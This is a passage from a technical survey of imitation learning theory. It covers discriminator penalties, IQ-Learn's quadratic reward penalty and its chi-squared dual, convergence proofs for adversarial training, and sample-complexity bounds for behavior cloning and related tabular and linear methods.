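Updating the two players in turn can also keep training from converging. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, blamed much of the difficulty of earlier methods on training a reward and a policy against each other, which made the results sensitive to small implementation details. In a toy version of the game, let x be the expert's probability of some action minus the learner's, and let y be the reward for that action. The reward player adjusts y to raise the product xy, and the policy player adjusts x to lower it. If they take turns making gradient steps of size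 0.1, the pair (x, y) circles the solution at (0, 0) forever. If a penalty changes the payoff to xy − y²/2, the pair spirals inward, and its distance from the solution shrinks by about 5 percent per round. The average over all rounds converges even without the penalty, as the regret argument guarantees, but neural-network implementations normally keep only the latest policy.

Practitioners added penalties long before anyone had shown that they reduce the amount of data needed. They usually regularized the policy with an entropy bonus, but they regularized the reward in many different ways.

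### A comparison of seven discriminator penalties

Researchers had rarely compared these choices under the same conditions. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) built more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five were simulated locomotion tasks with demonstrations from a trained agent. In the other five, a robotic hand had to align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each came in two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one with demonstrations from a human. Each task had 11 demonstrations, thinned to every twentieth state-action pair.

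The comparison covered seven penalties on the discriminator. A gradient penalty and spectral normalization both limit how quickly the discriminator's output can change with its input. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks its weights, are standard in supervised learning. Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of expert and learner data, and an entropy bonus discourages confident classifications. The PUGAIL loss allows for the possibility that some of the learner's behavior is already as good as the expert's.

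In the main experiment, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents, each with 43 randomly drawn settings. They scored each agent by its average return throughout training, so the score also reflected how fast the agent learned. For each penalty they reported the 95th percentile of these scores, which is roughly what one could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

Spectral normalization did best overall, but the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly behind. On the four easiest locomotion tasks, a well-tuned discriminator did about as well without a penalty as with one. Penalties helped on the humanoid and hand tasks, and helped more with human demonstrations than with demonstrations from a trained agent. Orsini and colleagues suggest that the quirks of human behavior are easier to overfit, though they had only two tasks with human data.

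The benefit also depended on the discriminator's learning rate, which sets the size of its training steps. Without a penalty, the best rate was 100 to 300 times smaller than the best rate for the policy. The same was true with the entropy bonus and the PUGAIL loss, which change the training objective but not the network. The other five penalties were much less sensitive to the learning rate. Training the discriminator very slowly apparently acts as a penalty too, so an experiment with a fixed learning rate can make a penalty look necessary when slower training would have worked as well. An earlier study with a single configuration had concluded that off-policy methods, which reuse old episodes, need a gradient penalty, but Orsini and colleagues got excellent results without one on four of the same environments. On some tasks, such as Ant, the ranking of the penalties also depended on how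 the program rescaled the discriminator's inputs.

All this tuning used the true reward, which an imitation learner does not have. A penalty may therefore help a practitioner who can't search for the right learning rate more than it did in these comparisons.

The sign of the reward also affected the results. In half of the tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops the pen, so a reward that is always positive encourages the learner to prolong the episode whether or not it imitates the expert. Such a reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks. The advantage disappeared once the program treated the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward. Some of the apparent success of adversarial imitation on locomotion tasks may therefore have come from a built-in reward for staying upright. The finite-horizon model avoids this problem because every episode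 lasts H steps.

The penalty behind the later fast rates limits the size of the reward. It came from work on replacing the adversarial game with a single function and is not one of the seven penalties.

### IQ-Learn and the quadratic penalty

IQ-Learn relies on a property of the entropy bonus. For any reward, the best policy with an entropy bonus of weight 1 chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)), where the "soft" Q-function Q counts future entropy bonuses along with future rewards. The soft value of a state is V(s) = log Σₐ e^(Q(s, a)), and the reward follows from Q by subtraction:

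r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ·E[V(s′)]

One function Q therefore determines both a reward and the best policy for it. Garg and colleagues substituted these formulas into the game and obtained an objective that is concave in Q, so the learner only has to maximize over one function. With continuous actions, computing V exactly is intractable, so the practical algorithm again alternates between updating a Q-network and a policy network.

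From a single demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on Humanoid, close to the expert's 5,313 and far above the 233 of generative adversarial imitation learning. On Ant, the corresponding scores were 4,363, 4,700 and 2,299. On Hopper, the rewards IQ-Learn recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones.

In these experiments, the penalty on the reward was a multiple of the average of r² over the expert's states and actions. If the multiple is α/2, the best reward for the reward player is

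r* = (1/α)(1 − d^π/d^E)

where d^π and d^E are the learner's and the expert's occupancies of the state and action in question. This reward can't exceed 1/α, but it has no lower limit. With α = 2, an action that the expert takes with probability 0.01 and the learner with probability 0.5 gets a reward of −24.5, and one that the expert never takes gets minus infinity.

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, point out that this penalty caused instability with continuous actions, and that the IQ-Learn software in practice averaged r² over the learner's data as well as the expert's. The original derivation did not cover this change. Al-Hafez and colleagues analyzed it, and Zhou and colleagues later adopted the same penalty for the finite-horizon setting:

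ψ(r) = (α/2) Σₕ [ω · E over dₕ^E of rₕ² + (1 − ω) · E over dₕ^π of rₕ²]

Here α > 0 is the weight of the penalty, and ω, between 0 and 1, is the share of that weight applied to the expert's occupancy.

### The dual of the quadratic penalty

The conjugate of this penalty is easy to calculate if the reward can be any function, because the reward player can then solve for each state, action and step separately. Write e for the expert's occupancy at one of them, d for the learner's, and m = ωe + (1 − ω)d for the mixture of the two. The reward r at that point contributes

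(e − d)·r − (α/2)·m·r²

to the payoff. This is a downward parabola in r. Its slope, e − d − αmr, is zero at

r* = (e − d)/(αm)

where the contribution equals (e − d)²/(2αm). Adding up all states, actions and steps gives the loss that remains for the policy player:

(1/(2α)) Σₕ Σ₍s,a₎ (dₕ^E − dₕ^π)² / (ω dₕ^E + (1 − ω) dₕ^π)

This is a multiple of the Pearson chi-squared divergence, χ²(p‖q) = Σ (p − q)²/q for distributions p and q. Since e − m = (1 − ω)(e − d), the loss at each step is χ²(d^E‖m) divided by 2α(1 − ω)².

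Averaging over the mixture keeps the reward finite. The optimal reward r* is 1/(αω) for a state-action pair that only the expert reaches, −1/(α(1 − ω)) for one that only the learner reaches, and between these values otherwise. The loss per step is at most 1/(2αω(1 − ω)), which it reaches when the expert and learner share no state-action pairs. With α = 2 and ω = 1/2, r* lies between −1 and 1, and the loss per step lies between 0 and 1.

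A numerical example has a single state, two actions and one step, again with α = 2 and ω = 1/2. The expert chooses the actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the learner with 0.6 and 0.4. Without a penalty, and with rewards between −1 and 1, the reward player gives 1 to the first action and −1 to the second, for a gap of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. In the penalized game, these rewards would incur a penalty of 1, for a payoff of −0.6. The mixture is (0.7, 0.3), so the best rewards are 0.2/1.4 = 0.143 and −0.2/0.6 = −0.333. They give a gap of 0.095 and a penalty of half that, which leaves a payoff of about 0.048.

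| Learner's probabilities | Unpenalized gap | Its best rewards | Penalized value | Its best rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40 | 1, −1 | 0.0476 | 0.143, −0.333 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.20 | 1, −1 | 0.0133 | 0.067, −0.200 |
| 0.79, 0.21 | 0.02 | 1, −1 | 0.00015 | 0.006, −0.024 |
| 0.81, 0.19 | 0.02 | −1, 1 | 0.00016 | −0.006, 0.026 |

The last two rows show why the penalty steadies the alternation. When the learner's probability crosses the expert's 0.8, the unpenalized rewards jump from one extreme to the other, while the penalized rewards pass smoothly through zero.

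The table also shows that the penalized value is roughly quadratic in the mismatch. Moving the learner from 0.6 to 0.7 halves the unpenalized gap but divides the penalized value by 3.6, and the factor would be exactly 4 if the mixture did not change. The learner in the row with a penalized value of 0.013 can still fall short of the expert by 0.2 under an ordinary reward, even though such a small value suggests near-perfect imitation.

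Al-Hafez and colleagues also interpret the same calculation as least-squares regression. Completing the square in the payoff shows that the reward player fits r to the target 1/(αω) on the expert's data and −1/(α(1 − ω)) on the learner's. In the example, the targets are 1 and −1, and the expert's and learner's data each get half the weight. The first action therefore has weight 0.4 from the expert and 0.3 from the learner. Its fitted reward is the weighted average of the targets, (0.4 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.143, as before.

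Fixed targets also provide a way to value the end of an episode. IQ-Learn gave terminal states a value of zero. LS-IQ values an early end to the learner's episode as if the learner received the lower target forever, which comes to −100 with targets of ±1 and a discount factor of 0.99. In a small navigation task where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, agents reached the goal consistently with the LS-IQ rule but not with the IQ-Learn rule.

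In tests with 1 to 25 demonstrations on simulated locomotion tasks, LS-IQ matched or outperformed IQ-Learn, generative adversarial imitation learning and two other methods. How much the penalty contributed is unclear, because the largest gains in the ablation experiments, which remove one component at a time, came from replacing the expert's estimated Q-values with a constant. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify this step only by intuition and acknowledge that it changes the original problem. In theory, the policy player should also maximize r + (α/2)(1 − ω)r² instead of r alone, because the penalty depends on the learner's occupancy, but adding the extra term hardly affected the scores.

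### Does alternating training converge?

In the dual, the reward player finds the best reward for each policy, and the policy player minimizes the resulting divergence. Practical training only alternates gradient steps between the two. The penalized loss is convex in the occupancy measure, but the learner adjusts policy parameters, and the occupancy measure is a nonconvex function of them. Gradient steps might therefore stall at a poor policy or fail to converge.

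Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that training reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero under certain conditions. Their rewards are linear, r = w · φ(s, a), with w bounded in length. The objective includes a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² on the reward and a regularizer, such as an entropy bonus, on the policy. Each round takes one gradient step for the reward and one for the policy. The proof assumes unbiased gradient estimates with bounded variance, a policy that depends smoothly on its parameters, and an environment where the influence of the starting state decays exponentially. Within order 1/ε rounds, using batches of order 1/ε samples, at least one round has an expected squared gradient norm of at most ε.

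This theorem shows convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The best policy is a stationary point, but so is any other policy that no small change improves. Chen and colleagues call the result global convergence because it holds from any starting point, but they do not claim that the method finds the best policy.

Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, proved that several algorithms reach the global optimum. Their main condition is that the objective is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning it curves downward at least as sharply as −(μ/2)‖w‖² for some μ > 0. Each policy then has exactly one best reward, and a small change in the policy moves that reward only slightly. A few gradient steps are enough to find it, because each step shrinks the error by a constant factor. Guan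 and colleagues mostly represent the policy as a table of action probabilities, and they show that the gradient of such a policy is large whenever the policy is far from optimal. The learner therefore can't get stuck at the stationary points that limit the theorem of Chen and colleagues.

With linear rewards, the difference between the expert's and the learner's values is linear in w, so it has no curvature. Adding a penalty such as (μ/2)‖w‖² creates curvature in every direction. The occupancy-weighted penalty, which for linear rewards equals α/2 times the average of (w · φ)² over the mixture, creates curvature only in directions that change the reward at some state and action that the expert or learner visits.

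In each round of these algorithms, the reward player takes several gradient steps and the policy player takes one. The table gives the rate for each type of policy step, omitting logarithms and factors of 1/(1 − γ). The error is the maximum of the penalized objective over rewards, minus the smallest possible value of that maximum.

| Policy step | Error after T rounds | Total samples for error ε |
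| --- | --- | --- |
| Projected gradient | 1/√T | 1/ε⁴ |
| Frank-Wolfe | 1/√T | 1/ε⁴ |
| Natural gradient | 1/√T, plus an approximation error | 1/ε⁴ |
| Trust region | 1/√T | 1/ε³ |
| Trust region with entropy bonus | 1/T | 1/ε² |

The trust-region method limits the KL divergence between successive policies. Adding an entropy bonus reduces the number of rounds needed from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. Each round uses about 1/ε samples, so the total falls from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε². The bonus also changes the objective, so the last two rows describe convergence to different optima.

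Guan and colleagues also show that the unpenalized gap is at most ε plus the largest value of the penalty over the reward class. If the penalty is (μ/2)‖w‖² and w has length at most 1, this bound is μ/2 + ε, so it guarantees a gap of 0.1 only if μ is below 0.2. But reducing μ weakens the curvature that the proof relies on and shrinks the step sizes it permits.

In *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty on the reward and kept the entropy bonus. They aimed to recover a reward under which the expert is nearly optimal. The reward is linear in k features, and each round takes one gradient step on the reward and one approximate policy improvement step, with no inner loop. They assume a simulator that can start from any state and action, which removes the need for exploration, and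 that the intermediate policies visit important states often enough.

After T rounds, the expert's expected shortfall from the optimum under the averaged reward is at most of order 1/√T, plus the smallest shortfall possible under any reward in the class and an error from truncating the demonstrations to finite length. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes order 1/ε² samples from the simulator. The constant grows with the number of states and actions because the algorithm estimates a Q-value for every state-action pair in every round.

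A guarantee for the policy requires more samples. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the expert's shortfall under a reward equals τ/(1 − γ) times the average KL divergence of the expert's action probabilities from those of the best policy for that reward. By Pinsker's inequality, this divergence is at least twice the squared total variation distance. Guaranteeing a distance of at most ε therefore requires a shortfall of order ε², which takes order 1/ε⁴ samples. The argument covers every state only if the expert visits every state with positive probability.

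### Optimization error and statistical error

These rates describe how quickly an algorithm solves the game it is playing. If that game uses a fixed set of demonstrations, its solution still differs from the expert. Let Ĝap(π) be the unpenalized gap between a policy π and the demonstrations, and let ε_E be the estimation error from the previous section. The policy π̂ that the algorithm returns satisfies

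Gap(π̂) ≤ [Ĝap(π̂) − min over π of Ĝap(π)] + 2ε_E

One ε_E comes from replacing the demonstrations with the true expert, as in the regret argument. The other ε_E bounds the minimum, because the learner could choose the expert's own policy. More rounds can reduce the bracketed term, which is the optimization error, but they don't change ε_E, which is a statistical error.

The algorithms with total sample counts in the table above avoid this issue because they draw a fresh batch of expert data for every reward step, so they have no fixed dataset to overfit. However, they need an expert who keeps demonstrating throughout training. The 1/ε² in the last row is therefore a total sample count rather than a value of N, and the T in the 1/T rate beside it is the number of rounds of computation.

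The bound of Renard and colleagues does not depend on N because their proof replaces the demonstrations' average features with the expected ones and includes only the error from truncating the trajectories. However, the learned reward depends on the same demonstrations, so chance errors in them do not cancel. A complete bound would need an additional term of order √(log k/N)/(1 − γ) for k bounded features and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

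Chen and colleagues do treat the statistical error, in a separate theorem about the unpenalized game. They assume that the expert's behavior has settled into a steady state and that distant parts of a trajectory are almost independent. A long demonstration then counts as many samples, and n demonstrations of T steps have an effective sample size of nT/ζ, where ζ grows with the time the process takes to forget its past. If a policy comes within ε of the smallest gap to the demonstrations, its gap to the true expert exceeds the smallest possible one by at most ε plus a term of order

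√(log 𝒩/(nT/ζ))

where 𝒩 is the covering number of the reward class. For a neural network with D layers of width d, log 𝒩 is of order d²D, up to logarithmic factors.

This theorem requires a policy that nearly minimizes the gap to the demonstrations, but the convergence theorem in the same paper guarantees only a stationary point of a penalized objective. The two results therefore do not combine into a guarantee for the policy that training returns. Even with a perfect optimizer, the statistical bound shrinks only at the slow rate as the number of demonstrations grows.

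## Counting samples in tabular and linear problems (2020 to 2024)

This slow rate is avoidable in some tasks. In a tabular problem with a deterministic expert, behavior cloning reaches the fast rate without running any episodes. Rajaraman and colleagues proved this in 2020, along with a matching limit for any method that uses only demonstrations. Rewards in this section lie between 0 and 1 at each step unless stated otherwise, so the largest possible shortfall is H.

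### What behavior cloning costs

Suppose the learner copies the expert's action wherever it has seen one and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. If the expert is deterministic, the learner can only err in a state that no demonstration visited at that step. A state that the expert visits with probability p is missing from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds p(1 − p)^N to the expected probability of meeting an unseen state. This product peaks at about 0.37/N when p is about 1/N, because common states almost always appear in the data and very rare ones are seldom visited. Summed over all |S| states, the expected probability is at most about 0.37|S|/N per step.

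Because errors compound, the expected shortfall is at most of order H² times this probability, which is |S|H²/N. Order |S|H²/ε demonstrations are therefore enough to reduce the expected shortfall to ε.

Rajaraman and colleagues also found an environment in which no method can improve on this order using demonstrations alone. At every step, the expert's action sends the agent to a random state. This is usually the same common state, but each of |S| − 2 rare states has probability 1/(N + 1). Any other action leads to a bad state with no reward and no exit. At each step, more than a third of the rare states are missing from the data, so the learner cannot know the right action there. The limit holds even for a learner that runs N episodes and asks the expert what to do in every state it reaches, since it misses rare states just as often.

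Part of the dependence on H arises because the expert may use a different rule at every step, so the learner has H separate tables to fill in. For a deterministic expert that uses the same rule at every step, Foster and colleagues later bounded the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories by a quantity that does not grow with H.

When the expert is stochastic, cloning plays each action in a state with the same frequency as the expert did in the recorded visits to that state. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that its expected shortfall is at most of order |S|H² log N/N, regardless of the number of actions. A recorded action picked at random is a draw from the expert's policy, so the learner, averaged over datasets, behaves like the expert until it reaches an unseen state.

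This fast rate for stochastic experts applies to the average return under a fixed reward, but not to the imitation gap. With one state, one step and two actions, the cloned action frequencies are right on average over datasets, so the expected shortfall under any fixed reward is exactly zero. In a typical dataset, though, they are off by order 1/√N. The imitation gap is also of that order, because the reward player picks its reward based on which way the learner erred.

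### Why matching the raw frequencies is slow

Adversarial methods also use information about how the environment responds. To measure how much that information helps, Rajaraman and colleagues assumed that the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly and so needs no episodes.

The obvious approach is to choose the policy whose occupancy measure is closest in total variation to the frequencies in the N demonstrations. With a deterministic expert, at most |S| state-action pairs have positive probability at each step. The observed frequency of a pair with probability p differs from p by order √(p/N), and these errors add up to at most order √(|S|/N) per step, or H√(|S|/N) over an episode. The learner's gap is at most of the same order, so order |S|H²/ε² demonstrations are enough to reduce it to ε.

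For a fixed N, this bound grows linearly with H, whereas the bound for cloning grows quadratically. But cloning has the smaller bound once N exceeds |S|H². With 100 states and 100 steps, and ignoring constants, the two bounds are equal at a million demonstrations, where both limit the shortfall to 1 point out of 100.

Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues proved in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) that raw matching can be this slow. In a simplified version of their example, each episode starts with a choice between two actions. The first leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and the second always leads to room B. The agent then stays in that room for 100 steps, earning a point for each step in room A. The expert always takes the first action.

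Suppose that 45 of 100 demonstrations end up in room A. The learner can reproduce this frequency by taking the second action a tenth of the time. This creates a mismatch with the expert's actions at the fork but removes one at each of the 100 later steps, so the total distance falls. The learner then earns 45 points on average, compared with the expert's 50. With 10,000 demonstrations, a typical chance deviation is a tenth as large and lowers the learner's average by half a point. Behavior cloning matches the expert's 50 points, because a single demonstration shows the right action at the fork.

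Training both kinds of learner and keeping the better one does not always work. Swamy and colleagues point out that a single environment can combine this example with one where cloning fails.

### Replaying the expert's known actions

In the fork example, the learner already has the information it needs. It has seen the expert's action and knows where that action leads, so it can calculate that the rooms are equally likely. In their 2020 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues built an algorithm called MIMIC-MD on this idea:

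1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Copy the expert's action in every state that the first half visits, separately for each step.
3. Estimate the expert's occupancy measure in two parts. For trajectories that stay within the states from the first half, calculate the probabilities from the known dynamics. For trajectories that leave those states at some point, count frequencies in the second half.
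4. Among the policies that copy the expert as in step 2, choose the one whose occupancy measure is closest to the estimate for trajectories that leave the known states.

The counts have to come from the second half because every trajectory in the first half stays within the states that the first half visits.

The expert meets an unseen state with probability at most of order |S|/N per step, so it leaves the known states by step t with probability at most of order |S|t/N. Only this probability, m, has to be estimated by counting. The counting errors across the |S| states add up to at most √(|S|m/N), which is |S|√t/N when m = |S|t/N. Summing over the steps gives a shortfall of order |S|H^(3/2)/N. The fast 1/N rate returns because the counting error scales with √(m/N) and m itself shrinks as 1/N.

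In the example with 100 states and 100 steps, MIMIC-MD needs 100,000 demonstrations for a shortfall of 1 point, instead of a million. For a shortfall of 0.1, MIMIC-MD needs 1 million, cloning needs 10 million and raw matching needs 100 million.

Knowing the dynamics does not help a learner that only maximizes the likelihood of the recorded actions. With a deterministic expert, every policy that copies those actions has the same likelihood, however badly it behaves in states that were not recorded. For a stochastic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues had no better upper bound with known dynamics than the bound for behavior cloning, because seeing one action in a state does not reveal the expert's policy there.

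Swamy and colleagues extended the method to problems where states rarely repeat. Instead of calculating probabilities, they run the cloned policy many times in a simulator, which they call replay estimation. A function M(s, t) between 0 and 1 expresses how confident the learner is that the cloned policy matches the expert in state s at step t. The weight P of a trajectory up to step t is the product of these values so far. For any reward function f, the estimate of the expert's expected reward at step t is then

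average over replays of P · f + average over demonstrations of (1 − P) · f

The product is necessary because one doubtful action early on can lead the replay to states the expert would not have reached. In their analysis, which assumes among other things that few states lie close to a boundary between two actions, the bounds satisfy, up to constants,

bound for replay ≤ bound for raw matching × √(bound for cloning / H)

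If the two bounds on the right are H/√N and H²/N, the product is H^(3/2)/N, so replay can improve on both. In practice, Swamy and colleagues trained several cloned networks and set the confidence according to how much the networks' actions differed. Replay improved plain matching on simulated walking and hopping tasks with added noise.

### The remaining horizon factor

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) showed that H^(3/2) is the best possible dependence on the horizon with known dynamics and at least three states. In a four-state illustration of the proof, the agent begins in a waiting state and, at each step, moves to a fork with probability 1/N. One action at the fork leads to a state that gives one point at every remaining step, and the other leads to a state that gives none. The expert's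 action at the fork can differ from step to step.

When N is well above H, an average of about one demonstration is at the fork at each step, and at more than a third of the steps none is. The expert's choices at those steps are unknown, and each affects the probability of being in the rewarded room by about 1/N. If the choices resemble independent coin tosses, their sum varies by order √H, so no learner can predict this probability at the last step with error below order √H/N. Summed over all steps, the error in the predicted return is of order H^(3/2)/N. This also limits imitation, because a learner that imitated more accurately could use its own return to estimate the expert's.

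An expert who is optimal for the true reward would make the same choice at every fork, so observing one choice would reveal the rest. For such experts, Rajaraman and colleagues reduced the shortfall in the four-state example to order H/N, up to logarithms. In three-state environments that give a reward only at the last step, they removed the dependence on H entirely. They left open whether optimality removes the extra √H in general. When the learner does not know the dynamics, the expert's optimality does not help in the worst case.

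### Why one demonstration can be enough

The 2020 divergence bounds of Xu, Li and Yu are also better for adversarial methods on long tasks. In the discounted model, if the cloned policy's average KL error is ε, its shortfall is at most of order √ε/(1 − γ)², and a three-state example shows that the squared factor is sometimes unavoidable. The earlier bound for adversarial matching is of order √ε/(1 − γ), which is smaller by a factor of 100 when γ = 0.99.

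However, the two values of ε measure different errors, which shrink at different rates. With m recorded state-action pairs and a deterministic expert, the cloning bound falls as 1/m, while the estimation error in the adversarial bound falls as 1/√m. Xu, Li and Yu therefore did not claim that adversarial imitation is better overall.

Neither this analysis nor the tabular bound of H√(|S|/N) explains why adversarial methods do so well with a single demonstration. The tabular bound guarantees nothing until N exceeds |S|. Xu and colleagues (2022) gave each method one demonstration of Hopper, a one-legged robot. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the average shortfall from the expert's score was 2,543 points for behavior cloning and 33 for total variation matching. With 2,000 steps, behavior cloning's shortfall grew to 6,241, while total variation matching did slightly better than the expert.

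Their explanation starts from the fact that a robot that falls cannot get up again. They defined a class of environments with good and bad states. In a good state, the expert's action earns a point and can lead to any good state, while every other action leads to a bad state. Bad states earn nothing and cannot be left. They proved that in these environments, total variation matching with known dynamics takes the expert's action in every good state, including those missing from the data, at every step but the last.

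An example with two good states and two steps shows how this works. The two good states are equally likely at the start, and again after the expert's action. The learner has two demonstrations. Both start in the first state, and at step 2 one is in the first state and the other is in the second. Let β be the probability that the learner takes the expert's action in the second state at step 1, where it has no data.

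At step 1, the value of β does not affect the match, because the demonstrations include no action in the second state. But with probability (1 − β)/2 the learner is in a bad state at step 2, where the expert never goes. Adding the absolute differences over both steps gives a total of 2 − β, so the best match has β = 1. The learner recovers the missing action because a mistake would cause a mismatch later in the episode. Behavior cloning picks one of the two actions at random in the unseen state and loses half a point on average. Xu and colleagues call their proof, which works backward from the last step, a stage-coupled analysis.

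The learner has no later mismatch to guide it at the last step, so its total shortfall is at most of order min{1, √(|S|/N)}, however long the episode. In a simulation with 20 states, 1,000 steps and one demonstration, cloning lost 999 points and matching lost 0.7. The summed absolute error of the estimated occupancy measure was 1,895 out of a maximum of 2,000. Arguments that bound the gap by this estimation error, such as the three-term split for no-regret players, cannot explain matching's small loss. The class includes the environment that Rajaraman and colleagues used to prove the limit for learning from demonstrations alone.

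The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for a learner that only approximately minimizes the distance. If its total distance exceeds the minimum by η, the bound on the shortfall grows by 8η/c, where c is the smallest probability, under the learner's policy, of being in one particular good state at a later step after taking the expert's action in another. This probability cannot exceed one over the number of good states, so in a large environment the optimization error would have to be tiny for the bound to stay useful. In the simulations, η/c was about 0.4, which adds more than 3 points to the bound, but the optimization error evidently did not spoil the results.

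The advantage disappears when actions don't affect later states. Suppose the agent stays in its initial state whatever it does, and only the expert's action earns a point. Each of two states is equally likely, but 4 of 10 demonstrations start in the first and 6 in the second. In the first state, the learner can take the expert's action only 80 percent of the time and still match the data as well as the expert's own policy does. It then loses 0.1 points per step on average. Cloning loses nothing, because the demonstrations include the expert's action in both states. For a learner that chooses at random among equally good matches, Xu and colleagues proved a worst-case shortfall of order H√(|S|/N) once N exceeds |S|.

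### Optimism inside the game

When the dynamics are unknown, the learner must use its episodes to discover where actions lead. It needs to explore even though the expert has already shown a good way through the environment. With few demonstrations, the learner will reach states that the expert's data do not cover, and it must know how to get back to the states they do.

Shani and colleagues solved this problem for tabular environments with optimism. Their algorithm, online apprenticeship learning, repeats the following steps in every episode:

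1. Run the current policy and update the estimated transition probabilities.
2. Calculate the policy's Q-function for the current reward under this estimated model, adding a bonus to each state and action that shrinks with the number of visits.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by an exponential factor that grows with its estimated Q-value, and rescale.
4. Raise the reward where the expert's estimated occupancy exceeds the learner's, lower it where the learner's is greater, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.

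After n visits to a state and action, the estimated next-state probabilities have a total error of order √(|S|/n). The future reward is at most H, so a bonus of order H√(|S|/n) is large enough to offset the resulting error in value. The optimistic value of the expert's policy is then at least its true value, even though the learner does not know that policy. The policy player's regret is therefore at most the amount by which the algorithm overestimates the value of its own policies, plus the regret of the exponential updates.

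The overestimate comes from the bonuses along the learner's own trajectories. For one combination of step, state and action, the sum of 1/√i over visits i = 1 to n is of order √n. K episodes of H steps make HK visits, spread over H|S||A| combinations, so these sums add up to at most order H√(|S||A|K). Multiplying by H√|S| gives a regret of order H²|S|√(|A|K). The bonuses depend only on uncertainty about the dynamics, so the argument still works when the reward changes in every episode.

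Shani and colleagues obtained the following bound on the total regret relative to the expert, for the worst reward in the class:

H²|S|√(|A|K) + K√(H³|S||A|/N)

Dividing by K gives the imitation gap of the averaged policy, and the second term, which comes from the demonstrations, no longer depends on K. The earlier Hoeffding bound for a finite reward class bounds this term, because the worst reward is always 0 or 1 at each step, state and action, so there are only 2^(H|S||A|) candidates. The argument works for any expert, deterministic or stochastic, and gives the slow rate in both N and K.

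Shani and colleagues tested the bonuses by running the algorithm with and without them in a small environment, averaging over 400 runs for each number of demonstrations. Regret was consistently lower with the bonuses, even when the demonstrations supplied the initial model of the dynamics. Starting from a cloned policy also helped, though cloning alone was enough when demonstrations were plentiful.

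### Linear dynamics

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, replaced the table with a linear mixture model. The transition probabilities are Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a, s′) · θₕ, where the function φ is known and θₕ is a vector of d unknown numbers. For example, an engineer might have d simulators of a robot and assume that the real robot behaves like a weighted mixture of them. The learner then has to estimate only the weights.

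Their algorithm fits θₕ by regression on past steps, using it to predict the estimated value of the state that followed each step. The bonus is large for inputs in directions where the regression has little data. The reward is also linear, and each update to it compares the expert's average features with those of a single new episode.

The regret is of order H²d^(3/2)√K + KH^(3/2)d/√N, up to logarithms. The reward at each step in this model can be as large as √d, so dividing the regret by √d puts it on the common scale. Reaching an error of ε then takes order H³d/ε² demonstrations and H⁴d²/ε² episodes. These bounds don't depend explicitly on the number of states, but they help only if d is small. A tabular problem is the special case with d = |S|²|A|, for which the bound on episodes grows as |S|⁴, compared with |S|² in the tabular analysis.

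Liu and colleagues also analyzed a learner that cannot run episodes but has N₂ additional trajectories from another source. This learner subtracts the bonus instead of adding it, which makes the policy less likely to rely on poorly understood parts of the environment. If the additional trajectories cover the expert's behavior well enough, they add an error of order 1/√N₂ to the 1/√N error from the demonstrations.

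In a different linear model, the transition probability is φ(s, a) · μₕ(s′), with known features φ and an unknown function μₕ. Luca Viano and colleagues studied this model in the 2024 paper *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without Exploration Assumptions*. Earlier work on the discounted version needed order 1/ε⁵ trajectories from the environment and assumed that the learner's policies already explore well. Viano and colleagues dropped that assumption and reduced the number of trajectories to order 1/ε⁴, and to order 1/ε² with a finite horizon.

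### Exploring first and reusing old episodes

None of these methods for unknown dynamics has the fast rate in N that MIMIC-MD achieves with known dynamics. Tian Xu and colleagues recovered that rate in 2023 with MB-TAIL, in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*. The learner first explores without any reward until its model of the environment is accurate enough to evaluate policies under every reward in the class. It then runs adversarial imitation inside the model. The target it tries to match is an estimate of the expert's occupancy measure, which it obtains with the replay idea by running a cloned policy in the real environment.

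With a deterministic expert, MB-TAIL needs on the order of |S|H^(3/2)/ε demonstrations, the same order as when the dynamics are known, and H³|S|²|A|/ε² episodes. Exploring first reduces the number of episodes by a factor of H compared with online apprenticeship learning. The number of episodes still grows as 1/ε² because the model's transition probabilities are estimated by averaging samples.

In practice, learners save episodes by training the discriminator on data from earlier policies, even though the current policy behaves differently. In *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), Yilei Chen and colleagues showed that a learner making K policy updates can reuse data from its most recent policies without correcting for this difference and still converge, as long as the number of those policies grows more slowly than √K. This limit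 is plausible because a no-regret policy player typically changes its policy by order 1/√K per update, so policies far fewer than √K updates apart are still similar.

### Demonstrations and episodes compared

The table lists the number of demonstrations and episodes for an error of ε. Rewards are between 0 and 1 at each step, and the counts omit constants and logarithmic factors. For the finite-horizon method of Viano and colleagues, the table gives only the dependence on ε. The result for cloning a stochastic expert concerns the expected return under a fixed reward.

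| Method | Source | Dynamics | Expert | Demonstrations N | Episodes K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
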